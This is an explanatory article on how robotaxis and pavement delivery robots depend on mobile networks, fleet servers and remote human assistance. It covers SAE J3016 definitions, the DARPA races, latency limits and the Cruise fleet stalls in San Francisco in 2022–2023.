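# Robotaxi and delivery-robot dependence on mobile networks and remote human assistance

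## What a driverless vehicle does on board and what it gets over the mobile network

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. A delivery robot, usually a small wheeled box that travels on the pavement, does similar work for meals and parcels. Both carry an automated driving system, the on-board hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. They also use a mobile data connection, the operator's own computers and remote staff who answer questions about confusing scenes. When one of these supports fails, many of an operator's vehicles may stop at about the same time. This is called a fleet stall, and it happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. In a stall, it matters whether a vehicle can still drive to a destination on its own, pull over, or only stop where it is.

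Waymo, the largest US robotaxi service, is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and has grown quickly. It had 4,488 vehicles at the end of November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

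### One trip from booking to drop-off

A trip begins when the passenger's phone sends a request to the fleet server, the company computers that assign trips, send map and road-closure updates, and pass messages between vehicles and staff. The server picks a free car and sends it the pick-up point and destination over the mobile network.

Engineers treat this step as separate from driving. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, the driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not scheduling trips or choosing destinations. An empty car that loses its connection to the server just after a drop-off can therefore still drive, but it has no next instruction. This affects a good part of a fleet, since Hubbard found that nearly half the miles Waymo now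 drives are without a passenger.

The car already has most of what it needs to drive on board. Operators typically load a detailed map of the service area in advance, with lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. During the trip, the server sends changes that the stored map lacks, such as a street closure the fire brigade made ten minutes ago. New software and larger map revisions also come over a network, but they can wait until the car is back at its depot.

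The car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. The on-board computers work out the car's position by matching fixed features against the stored map. They then classify the moving objects nearby, predict where each will go, choose a path and send commands to the steering and brakes. The computers repeat these steps many times a second without waiting for data from the mobile network.

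Collision avoidance has to stay in the car because of latency, the delay between sending information over the network and its arrival. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 13.4 metres in a second. Suppose a remote worker had to see a child step into the road, take one second to react and send back a braking command. The car would travel about 17 metres before its brakes responded if the worker were in the United States, and about 20 metres if they were abroad. Half of all messages take longer than the median, so the distance could be greater.

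Remote staff deal with slower problems. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains what happens when, for example, a car reaches roadworks with cones in an odd pattern. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. A staff member looks at live pictures from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the system has detected, and can rewind the video. The reply may mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. The driving system checks the reply against its own sensor data and can reject it. Sometimes the car still doesn't move, and a roadside crew has to retrieve it.

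Operators choose how much a vehicle depends on a reply from remote staff, and several described their choices in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe when staff do not reply. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a truck that gets no reply carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that its cars may contact staff as an extra check even when the system can confidently proceed. Such a message is a confirmation request, a request for remote staff to check the vehicle's reading of a scene before it proceeds. Waymo also wrote that the system resolves the vast majority of its own requests before anyone answers. A car that is stopped while waiting for a reply may therefore have been able to drive on if its maker had set a slightly higher threshold for contacting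 staff.

A passenger who needs help during the ride talks to a person over the car's mobile connection. Tesla's remote staff can speak with riders and lock or unlock the doors, according to Tesla's letter to Markey. At the destination, the on-board system finds a place to stop and the passenger gets out. Payment goes through the server. Waymo's staff may check whether the car is empty and clean, and then the server assigns the next trip.

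### Remote assistance, remote driving and the minimal risk condition

Companies and regulators rely on J3016 for their vocabulary. The 2021 text is still the published version, though a revision has been in progress since August 2023, according to the project entry for *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* at DIN, the German standards institute.

SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives to a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when the driving system cannot manage a situation. In one of its examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The vehicle controls its own steering, braking and speed throughout. In remote driving, a distant person performs some or all of those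 tasks in real time over the network and can overrule the driving system. Tesla uses remote driving only as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

The purpose of remote assistance is largely economic. According to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, it spares the operator the cost and delay of sending someone to free a stuck vehicle. Safety is supposed to come from elsewhere, and the levels of automation are relevant here.

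SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and robotaxis are Level 4. At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over if equipment fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. At Level 4 the system must handle these situations itself by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". A manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to that state, such as pulling over or stopping in lane, is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

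By definition, then, a Level 4 system must stop the vehicle without human help. If a robotaxi occasionally needed a remote person to take over and bring it to safety, SAE International would class its system as Level 3, however well it drove the rest of the time. But the manufacturer assigns the level, so "Level 4" on a permit application describes what the manufacturer intended the system to do. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify the level.

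Level 4 also does not require the car to finish its trip. The minimal risk condition exists for trips that end early. Even a Level 5 system, which must drive wherever a typical human driver could, may pull over in a white-out snowstorm and wait. A Level 4 system has a narrower set of operating conditions, which its maker defines and which can include network coverage. If coverage is included, a lost connection puts the car outside its permitted conditions, and a car that stops in response still meets the Level 4 requirements. The Level 4 definition is therefore of little help in predicting whether a robotaxi will finish its trip after losing its connection.

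The minimal risk condition is also vague about where the car may stop. SAE International accepts anything from a halt in the current lane to a drive back to the depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings. A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that this makes the requirement circular. If the condition is whatever stop a system can manage, then any system that can stop achieves it, and nothing separates Level 3 from Level 4.

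The essay proposes splitting the term in two. An "attainable" condition is the best stop a particular system can make given its faults and limits. An "expected" condition is the stop a fully working system should make in the same car on the same road, normally outside the lanes of moving traffic. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane meets both conditions, because even a fully working system could do no better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but it does not meet the expected condition.

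A lost mobile connection looks more like the deer case than the driveshaft case, because the car's wheels, brakes and sensors still work, and a human driver whose phone went dead could easily reach the kerb. On this reading, a robotaxi that blocks a lane because it has lost its signal has failed, even if it complies with J3016. In the operator's defence, a narrow street with parked cars on both sides may have no free kerb, and the essay acknowledges that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. Stopping in a freeway lane is far more dangerous than stopping on a side street, where traffic is slower. Waymo's cars are currently off US freeways; *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company paused that service in November 2026. The pause followed trouble with closed lanes and was unrelated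 to connectivity.

Waymo calls its cars "fully autonomous", while SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" and would call a system that depends on outside communication for important functions "cooperative rather than autonomous". Which description fits a particular robotaxi depends on what it can do by itself, which has to be established with evidence.

### Three failures and how they look from the street

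A vehicle may lose its radio link in a tunnel, when a mobile mast loses power, or when too many phones are using the network at once. The fleet server and the staff are working normally but cannot reach the car. A single robotaxi pulls over with its hazard lights on, or stops in its lane, while others a few streets away carry on. If coverage fails across a whole district, the stopped cars cluster there. Designs vary, but some operators make their vehicles stop on purpose. Motional told Markey in a letter that its vehicles carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection drops while staff are helping. It described stopping as a precaution that also lets the company keep track of its fleet. Motional maintains that its system can operate safely with degraded communications.

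If the fleet server fails, the cars still have a good mobile signal, as do the phones of people nearby, but the cars receive no trip assignments, road closures or replies. How far each car gets depends on what it had stored and what its maker programmed for this case. Some may finish their current trip and then sit idle, while others may stop at once. An observer can recognise a server failure because cars halt at about the same time in districts that share neither a traffic problem nor a mobile mast, possibly in several cities, and the booking app stops working too.

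Remote assistance can also fail when the links and servers work but too few people are free to answer. Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. That is one person for every 43 cars, which is workable as long as questions are short and arrive at scattered times. In an invented but plausible example, each reply takes 30 seconds, so 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. A thousand cars that each send one request an hour produce about 17 a minute, which leaves the staff mostly idle. But if a power cut turns off traffic lights and all thousand cars send a request within the same minute, the last reply goes out seven minutes later. By then, many of the cars that got an early reply have reached another unlit traffic light and sent another request.

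To a bystander, this failure looks patchy. Cars stop at intersections, often at the front of a line of traffic, then move off one by one as replies arrive. The Spokesman-Review reported that Waymo's staff faced a "concentrated spike" of requests in San Francisco in December 2025 while some cars stood at intersections.

An onlooker can learn very little from a single stopped car, because all three failures can leave it in the same lane with its lights flashing. The pattern across a city is more informative but can also mislead. A large power cut puts out traffic lights, which increases the number of requests for remote help, and may also take down mobile masts, which blocks the replies. The remedies have little in common, though. More staff can shorten a queue of requests but can't help a car that has no mobile connection. A second mobile network may restore the connection, but it won't shorten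 the queue.

### How a pavement delivery robot differs

As with robotaxis, a server assigns jobs to the small robots that carry meals along pavements, and a remote person can look through their cameras. J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads, so its terms apply to these robots only by analogy.

A delivery robot carries far less energy into a collision than a car does. A 50-kilogram robot moving at a walking pace of 6 kilometres per hour has about 70 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 30 miles per hour has about 180,000. Latency also matters less, because the robot rolls only about 40 centimetres in the 250 milliseconds that a message takes to reach Waymo's staff abroad. Routine remote driving is therefore realistic for delivery robots, though hard to justify for cars in city traffic, and an operator that relies on it depends more on the mobile connection.

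When a delivery robot loses its mobile connection, it can usually just stop. It seldom blocks a traffic lane, and pedestrians can walk around it. Stopping is a problem when the robot is halfway over a road crossing, or on a narrow pavement or dropped kerb, where a person in a wheelchair may be unable to get past.

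## From vehicles with no link to vehicles with a human on call, 2004–2021

### Two races across the desert

Today's robotaxis developed from vehicles that raced under a ban on outside help. In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a million-dollar prize for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to run without crews by 2015, and DARPA hoped a competition would speed up their development.

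DARPA's *Rules* from April 2003 required every vehicle to carry all its computers on board. On the route, a vehicle could receive an emergency-stop signal and freely available navigation signals such as GPS. At a checkpoint it could also exchange data with automatic servicing equipment. The rules banned all other communication, including radio, light or sound signals from a team to its vehicle. Teams needed DARPA's permission to collect data from their vehicle.

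GPS made the vehicles depend on an outside signal, but less than a mobile connection would have. Satellites broadcast the same signal to everyone, so a receiver doesn't need a reply or free network capacity. DARPA also warned teams that reception might fail and that parts of the route could be narrower than the positioning error.

The emergency stop was the only radio link between a moving vehicle and a person. A February 2003 draft of DARPA's *Rules* required a vehicle to halt if this link dropped and let it restart by itself once the link returned. Motional's cars now do something similar when they lose their connection while staff are helping. The emergency-stop section of the April rules omits the requirement to halt when the link drops. Under the February draft, a vehicle became ineligible for the prize if a team member pressed the stop button to prevent a driving mistake, because DARPA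 counted that as human help.

Fifteen vehicles started the first race in March 2004, and none finished. The best drove 7.4 miles of the 142-mile course, according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009).

DARPA (2006) told Congress that five of the 23 starters in the second race, in October 2005, completed the 132-mile route and that the winner averaged 19.1 mph. It also reported that 21 of the 23 went further than the best vehicle had the year before.

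The course was easier than its length suggests. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the winning car, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford University. Two hours before the start, each team received a file with 2,935 waypoints, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits, so the software never had to choose a route. When a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one and let the faster one pass. A DARPA crew with a stop control followed every vehicle.

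### City streets without pedestrians

The 2007 Urban Challenge took place on the streets of a closed air base in Victorville, California. DARPA again allowed no remote control. It gave the 11 finalists a map file two days before the race and a second file, listing the checkpoints to visit in order, five minutes before each start. These files served the same purpose as a robotaxi's stored map and fleet server, but nobody could update them once the vehicle had left. A crew with an emergency-stop control followed each robot, and DARPA's command centre could halt every robot on the course at once.

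Six of the 11 finalists completed the 52-mile course, but Urmson and colleagues note that three of them, from Cornell, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania, needed some human intervention. Boss from Carnegie Mellon University, Junior from Stanford and Odin from Virginia Tech finished without any, although Odin ran partly off the road for short periods because of a large GPS error. Officials had removed almost half the field by mid-morning and stopped one vehicle moments before it drove into a building.

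Judging by DARPA's 2007 competition, a vehicle with no data link could already reach a distant destination if the streets were simple enough. Vehicles drove at up to 30 mph, obeyed California traffic rules and took turns at four-way stops. DARPA supplied the other traffic, 30 cars with safety cages and professional drivers, though Urmson and colleagues put the number of human-driven vehicles at fifty. The course had no pedestrians, traffic lights, aggressive drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic.

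When Boss got stuck, it had no human to ask for help, so it relied on a recovery program that Urmson and colleagues designed so that the car "never gives up". If the lane ahead seemed blocked, the program aimed for points further along it. If that failed, the car reversed a short way to get a different view and tried again, and eventually it made a U-turn and took another route. At an intersection where no other vehicle moved, Boss waited 10 seconds and then crossed at no more than 5 mph. If the car had moved less than a metre in five minutes, the program chose a small random movement that might shake it loose or clear a false sensor reading.

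Boss needed this program 17 times in the final. Its first attempt worked 14 times, generally so smoothly that a spectator would have noticed nothing. The other three occasions took up more than half of the 11 minutes Boss spent in recovery. Twice the car turned round because its software had wrongly classified an empty lane as blocked by traffic, which added two miles in total to its journey.

A person looking through Boss's sensors would have seen immediately that the lane was empty, but the rules didn't allow anyone to look. On a closed course, a wrong U-turn only wasted time, but on a public street, a car that moves randomly or breaks more and more traffic rules until it gets free could hurt someone.

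### Why companies put people on call

Some of the same engineers went on to build commercial robotaxis. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson of the Boss team later led it. The project became Waymo in 2016.

Both had written or spoken about what the races left out. In Washington Technology's *Pedal to the metal* (2008), Urmson explained that drivers in dense traffic make eye contact and gesture to each other before changing lanes, which is hard to reproduce in software. Traffic light layouts differ between intersections. Pedestrians are harder to predict than cars because they can step sideways.

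Thrun's 2010 review, *Toward Robotic Cars*, argues that none of the DARPA races addressed slow changes to a road network either, such as new roads, shifted lanes and construction zones. This slightly overstates the case, since the 2007 qualifying courses included construction areas and roadblocks that forced the robots to turn back. But DARPA had set up these obstacles for a test, while new ones appear in a city every day. Thrun also expected that the technology would remain unable to handle some situations, and left open how best to use human intelligence when they occur.

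DARPA also had a crew following each robot, officials along the course, and people to separate two vehicles that bumped into each other. A taxi company that sent a crew after every car would need more staff than one with ordinary drivers. A remote worker, however, can do part of the crew's job for many cars.

Nissan presented a system of this kind, Seamless Autonomous Mobility, at the CES trade show in January 2017. It drew on software NASA had developed to supervise robots on other planets. In Nissan's main example, a driverless car reaches an accident where a police officer is directing traffic by hand and the only way past is to break the normal lane rules. The car stops and requests help. A remote worker, whom Nissan called a mobility manager, checks the camera images and sensor data and draws a safe path around the obstruction. The car then drives the path itself.

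Nissan also planned to send the new path to other cars heading for the same spot, which would reduce the number of requests from a single blocked street. The plan would help much less in an emergency that creates a different problem at each of a hundred intersections, and it would spread a worker's mistake to every car that received the path.

Waymo built up its remote staff at about the same time. Waymo's *Application Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018), filed in California for a fleet of 52 minivans, lists separate training for fleet response specialists, who help the cars, and rider support agents, who help the passengers. The specialists' course lasts more than two weeks and includes supervised practice, simulated escalations and a final assessment. Waymo could not have tested without a communication link that let remote staff talk with passengers, because the state's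 application form required one.

Better driving software would not remove the need for people to help passengers and police officers. Smart Cities Dive reported that early Waymo cars had a "Live Help" button on the ceiling and that the company ran a 24-hour telephone line for emergency crews. When a police officer stops a driverless car, there is no driver to show a licence, and after a crash somebody has to speak to the passengers. According to Waymo's guide for police, described by the NZ Herald, a car that detects a collision brakes to a full stop and immediately notifies the fleet response staff. If an airbag has inflated, the car also disables its driving system, and a Waymo employee may travel to the scene.

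### One request for help, step by step

The planning software usually initiates a request for human help. It may do so because it can't find a path that satisfies its rules, can't classify an object with enough confidence, or has made no progress for a set time. Waymo's published examples include an active emergency vehicle and a narrow street blocked by a truck.

Suppose a robotaxi meets an oncoming truck on a street with parked cars on both sides. The only free space is a private driveway, which Waymo's software normally avoids. The car stops and sends a question to a remote human, along with the usual live video and three-dimensional drawing. The drawing takes far less data than the raw laser measurements because it needs only the position, shape and speed of each object and the car's place on the map.

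The worker sees that the truck needs more room and that the driveway is clear, and proposes a path that uses the driveway. Even a path takes little data to send, because a few dozen points can describe it. In effect, the worker gives the car permission to relax one of its usual rules. Boss relaxed its rules when a timer ran out, but a person can make that judgement for a robotaxi with a working link.

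If a cyclist has entered the driveway since the worker looked, the car's check of the worker's answer should make it wait or reject the path. Waymo also says that a car may stop even after receiving advice, then resume by itself.

This check works best against physical dangers. Lidar can detect a wall across a proposed path, but not a worker's misunderstanding of a traffic rule or the purpose of some cones. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had relied on wrong information from remote staff when it passed a school bus with its stop sign out, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

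In an earlier case, which left a passenger stranded, The Verge reported in May 2021 that a Waymo car in Arizona had stopped before a right turn because cones closed off the lane it needed to enter. The car requested help from a fleet response specialist. Waymo later admitted that its staff had given the car incorrect guidance, which made it harder for the car to return to its route, and a roadside crew had to finish the trip. Remote assistance failed even though the connection and servers were working and a worker was available, because the advice was wrong and the car did not reject it.

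While a request for help is open, the car keeps processing its sensor data. Waymo says the scene may change in a way that solves the problem. For instance, a truck blocking the street may reverse out, so the car can drive on without an answer. This is one reason a count of requests would overstate how often cars need a person.

Remote driving removes most of these safeguards. The car has to send video and receive commands many times a second. A one-second gap in the video barely matters to someone deciding whether a driveway is clear, but it leaves someone steering a moving car unable to see where it is going. A remotely driven car therefore needs an on-board program that stops it safely when commands no longer arrive.

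### What the mobile network has to carry

Remote help puts unusual demands on a mobile network because most of the data travels on the uplink, from the car to the network. Phone users mainly download, so operators give the downlink most of the capacity, and a car's small transmitter is much less powerful than a mast's.

Video makes up nearly all of the data that a car sends to a remote worker. One uncompressed high-definition stream at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits per second, so the car has to compress the video heavily. If a compressed stream needs 4 megabits per second, a car sending video from eight cameras needs 32 megabits per second. A mast that can receive 100 megabits per second from all the devices in its area can then serve three such cars. Operators can send video from fewer cameras or reduce the picture quality, but then the worker sees less detail.

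A cluster of stopped robotaxis is a problem for the mobile network as well as for traffic. Ten cars waiting at neighbouring intersections may share one mast and all send video at once, congesting it as a crowd of phone users would. The cars still show a signal, but their video arrives late or freezes.

An operator can survey its service area for coverage gaps and avoid the worst streets, but the survey won't show gaps that appear later, such as when a mast loses power. A car may also have enough signal to receive a short message but not enough to send video.

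Each mast serves one or more areas called cells, and the network has to pass a car's connection from one cell to the next as it drives. This handover normally interrupts the data for a small fraction of a second. If it fails, the car has to find a cell and reconnect, which can take a second or more. A stationary car seldom changes cells, so one that has stopped to request help usually has a steadier connection than one that a person is steering remotely.

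Operators can fit cars with modems for two or more mobile carriers. The car may send the same data over each network, so that a copy arrives even if one fails, or split the video between them to gain capacity. The benefit depends on how independent the networks are. Two carriers often put their antennas on the same tower and may share a cable or power supply. A power cut can then disable both, although either can cover for an ordinary fault in the other.

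### Delay while driving and while standing still

In 250 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.1 metres at 10 mph and about 3.4 metres at 30 mph. A remote driver whose video is 250 milliseconds old therefore sees the car that far behind its true position. The driver's command also takes time to reach the car. If that took another 250 milliseconds, the car would travel about 2.2 metres in total at 10 mph and 6.7 metres at 30 mph, even if the driver reacted instantly.

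The delay impairs steering as well as braking. A remote driver who sees the car drift left turns the wheel right, but the picture doesn't change at once, so the driver may turn further. When both corrections take effect, the car swings too far right and the driver has to correct again. A person can learn to make small movements and wait for the result, but that only works at low speed.

*Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (Neumeier et al., 2019) tested how much delay drivers could manage. Twenty-eight people drove through several scenarios in a simulator, with delay added to imitate a mobile connection. The study measured how well they drove and how demanding they found the task. Driving was already worse at about 300 milliseconds, and participants lost confidence in remote driving during the study. Varying the delay during a drive did not consistently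 make performance worse, which is surprising because a changing delay should be harder to get used to.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this study to support its statement that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That goes somewhat further than the experiment, because a simulator can show that people steer less accurately but not how many crashes would result on a street. The figure is also not a sharp limit, since a vehicle travels three times as far during the same delay at 30 mph as at 10 mph.

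Recent figures suggest that ordinary connections are close to this range. In 2026, companies told Markey's office that their one-way delays averaged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Pictures can take much longer than replies. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to staff and 80 milliseconds back. These are self-reported averages, and the long delays in a crowded cell matter more to a remote driver than typical delays do.

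The on-board software in Thrun's two DARPA cars took about 300 milliseconds to respond to new sensor data. A remote driver with a 300-millisecond video delay would first see the picture at about the time those cars responded, and would still have to react.

Delay matters much less for a stationary car that requests advice, because the car travels no distance while the message is on its way. If a worker needs 30 seconds to study the scene and answer, a delay of 250 milliseconds each way adds half a second, or less than 2 per cent. With a delay ten times as long, the answer would arrive after 35 seconds, and the passenger would hardly notice the difference. The scene may have changed by then, but the car can check the answer against fresh sensor data before it moves. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that defines a dangerous level of delay for remote assistance.

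The advantage shrinks if the car requests help while it is still moving. A car travelling at a steady 30 mph that asks for help 60 metres before roadworks will reach them in about four and a half seconds. A worker who needs 30 seconds to respond will be too late, however good the connection is. The car has to slow down early or stop and wait, and it needs a safe place to do so.

A stationary car can also wait too long. If the radio link has failed completely, no answer will come, and the car may be blocking a lane. Its software then needs a rule for how long to wait and what to do afterwards. Boss had such rules in 2007, with a limit of 10 seconds at intersections and five minutes for everything else, but a wrong guess mattered less for Boss than it does for a robotaxi. A robotaxi maker has to decide whether its car should drive on cautiously, pull over to a kerb or stay where it is until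 someone fetches it.

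## Cruise: the first stalls of a driverless fleet, 2022–2023

Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), began driverless rides in the city in September 2021, started charging passengers in June 2022 and stopped its driverless service in October 2023. Its cars no longer carry passengers, so their record doesn't describe any fleet now on the road. But they stalled in groups many times, and journalists, city officials and federal regulators each recorded part of what happened.

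The cars were Chevrolet Bolts with added sensors and computers. They kept their steering wheels and pedals, so an employee who reached a stuck car could drive it away.

### Two outages in six weeks

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to riders, or use the system that normally let them move stopped cars to the side of the road.

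According to the documents, the cars sat stopped in the street, but a Cruise spokesperson told WIRED that the cars "were able to move over" using their fallback systems. Staff could no longer see the fleet, so they could not have watched this happen, although data stored in the cars might have shown it later. The spokesperson did not answer questions about other times cars had stopped in traffic. Neither account gives the number of cars or explains how they started moving again.

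The second outage came on the night of 28 June. According to internal messages obtained by WIRED, nearly 60 cars stopped across the city over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server. One driver, Calvin Hu, was near Golden Gate Park when Cruise cars stopped in front of, beside and behind him. He escaped by driving over the kerbs of the central reservation, and estimated that the blockage lasted at least 15 minutes.

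The best-known jam that night was on Gough Street, a main one-way road, near Fulton Street. Counts of the cars there vary, but 13 is the best supported. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) gave that figure in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and NHTSA used it when it questioned Cruise, as Roads & Bridges' *The NHTSA is Seeking Answers from Cruise on Traffic Disruptions* reported. SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Blocked SF Streets More Frequently Than We Knew* (2022) mentions at least eight cars, while an eyewitness quoted by the San Francisco Examiner, in a report that the AI Incident Database lists, said as many as 20 stood still for about two hours.

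Employees had to move the cars on Gough Street by hand, which took hours. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* adds that remote assistance recovered some of the vehicles, so at least some must have regained their connection.

Cruise later attributed the June stall to connectivity problems between the cars and their remote advisers. The cars stopped all over the city, which points to a problem at the server's end rather than a failed radio link, though Cruise's description could fit either. The messages don't show whether the server or the data line into it failed, and either failure would have affected the cars in the same way.

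The cars stopped at different times over a 90-minute period. If each car had stopped as soon as it lost contact with the server, a sudden failure would have stopped them all at once. The server may have failed gradually, or the cars may have kept driving until they needed something from it. The second explanation would fit what GM later told NHTSA about the cars' design.

An anonymous Cruise employee had already sent a warning letter in May 2022 to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides. According to The Drive, the employee described regular "vehicle retrieval events", in which cars stopped alone or in clusters, their fallback systems failed and someone had to collect them, sometimes with a tow truck. The CPUC approved Cruise's permit to charge for rides just over two weeks after the May outage, and would not say whether it had considered the letter.

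The outages may also have breached Cruise's other state permit, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which required Cruise, like Waymo, to have a two-way communication link with its driverless cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told WIRED that losing this link might violate the permit, though nobody had tested the rule in such a case.

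City records support part of the employee's account. The city transport agency's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (SFMTA, 2023) counts 92 unplanned stops in traffic lanes between 29 May and 31 December 2022, most of them involving Cruise. Witnesses saw several Cruise cars together in 15 per cent of the reported cases, and 88 per cent of the stops were on streets with public transport. The agency relied on calls from the public, mostly late at night, so it probably missed many stops. It also could not tell stops caused by a lost connection from those caused by a confusing set of cones, so the 92 stops can't serve as a count of network failures.

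### What GM told the federal regulator

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked hard or became immobile (NHTSA, 2022). GM was also asking the agency to approve the Origin, a new Cruise vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so NHTSA wanted to know how Cruise would prevent another stall like the one on Gough Street.

GM and Cruise replied in March 2023 that they had made technical and operational improvements and had seen no cluster of similar scale since June 2022. The City and County of San Francisco, which kept its own list, recorded two incidents with at least eight Cruise cars each on 11 and 12 May 2023. The city's filing gives a total of 21 incidents involving more than one car since September 2022, but the entries in its table add up to 28. Most involved only two cars.

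GM also said in its answers that the Origin would carry SIM cards from all three major US mobile carriers. If the connection still failed, the vehicle would continue to drive itself up to a certain threshold, "barring a need for a Customer Support or Remote Assistance call". GM kept the threshold secret, so it is unclear whether the vehicle could have continued for seconds or hours.

This is the clearest description of what a Cruise vehicle was supposed to do when it lost its connection. It could keep driving until it reached the threshold or needed human help, whichever came first. GM (2023) stated in its petition for the Origin that the vehicle used the same driving system as the cars already on the road, so the rule probably applied to those cars too, though GM described the three-carrier equipment only for the Origin.

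Under such a rule, how far a car gets depends mainly on how busy the streets are. It might finish its trip on an empty road at 3 a.m., but it might need help at the next corner if the street is crowded.

### North Beach, August 2023

On Thursday 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell rides across San Francisco at any hour. The next night, just after 11 p.m., up to ten Cruise cars stopped around Grant Avenue and Vallejo Street, two narrow streets in North Beach. They stood in the road with their hazard lights on and blocked the traffic behind them for 15 minutes, according to Jalopnik's *Ten Cruise Robotaxis Block Traffic Just Days After Expanding Operations*, which is also the source for the time and place.

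Cruise first blamed the mobile network. Outside Lands, a three-day music festival, was taking place in Golden Gate Park, more than four miles away. A Cruise manager told Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, that the festival had affected mobile connectivity and the "ability for RA [remote assistance] advisors to route cars", according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the police gave the same cause.

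Five days later Cruise changed its account. In KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), the company said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More people then touched the car, which delayed it further, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. Limited bandwidth slowed the advisers' replies. The cars resumed their routes after about 15 minutes.

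The second account is technically more plausible, because a crowd four miles away uses different masts from the cars in North Beach. The crowd might still have overloaded equipment deeper in a carrier's network. But the City and County of San Francisco pointed out that cars had stopped on two streets, and it wasn't obvious how a person touching one car could have blocked both.

In either version, the cars were waiting for human help. The messages arrived too slowly, and the lead car would not move without them. Nothing suggests that the server failed or that the radio link dropped completely. A shortage of free staff may have contributed, since Cruise was also using remote assistance to get its cars through the festival crowds. Without figures for how many advisers were on duty, it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the network and how much from waiting for a free adviser.

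Other cars stalled near the park itself, where the network explanation is more convincing. Cruise told KTVU that slow data and huge crowds had stopped its advisers from moving cars quickly, so field staff had to move several of them. According to Fortune (2023), a police officer drove one stalled car out of the way but could not take control of the others, and the street had to close. An officer could not have driven the Origin away, because it has no steering wheel. The city made a similar objection in its filing to NHTSA.

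After the festival, Cruise said that its cars could operate without remote advisers and would try to pull off the road if the network had problems. In KTVU's *Robotaxis under fire for stopping dead in San Francisco*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies driverless car safety, said instead that the vehicles needed continuous connectivity and that, by the companies' own account, they stopped when they lost it. GM took a position between the two when it told NHTSA that a car without a connection could keep driving only while it needed no help.

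Festivals are difficult for cars that rely on remote help over mobile networks, because the crowds that confuse the cars also congest the network. SIM cards from three carriers offer limited protection when people in the crowd are using all three.

### A pull-over that injured a pedestrian

A crash on 2 October 2023 showed that pulling over, which seems a natural alternative to stopping in traffic, can itself do serious harm. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned on the crash, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

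At about 9.29 p.m., a Cruise car with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. The Cruise car ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her.

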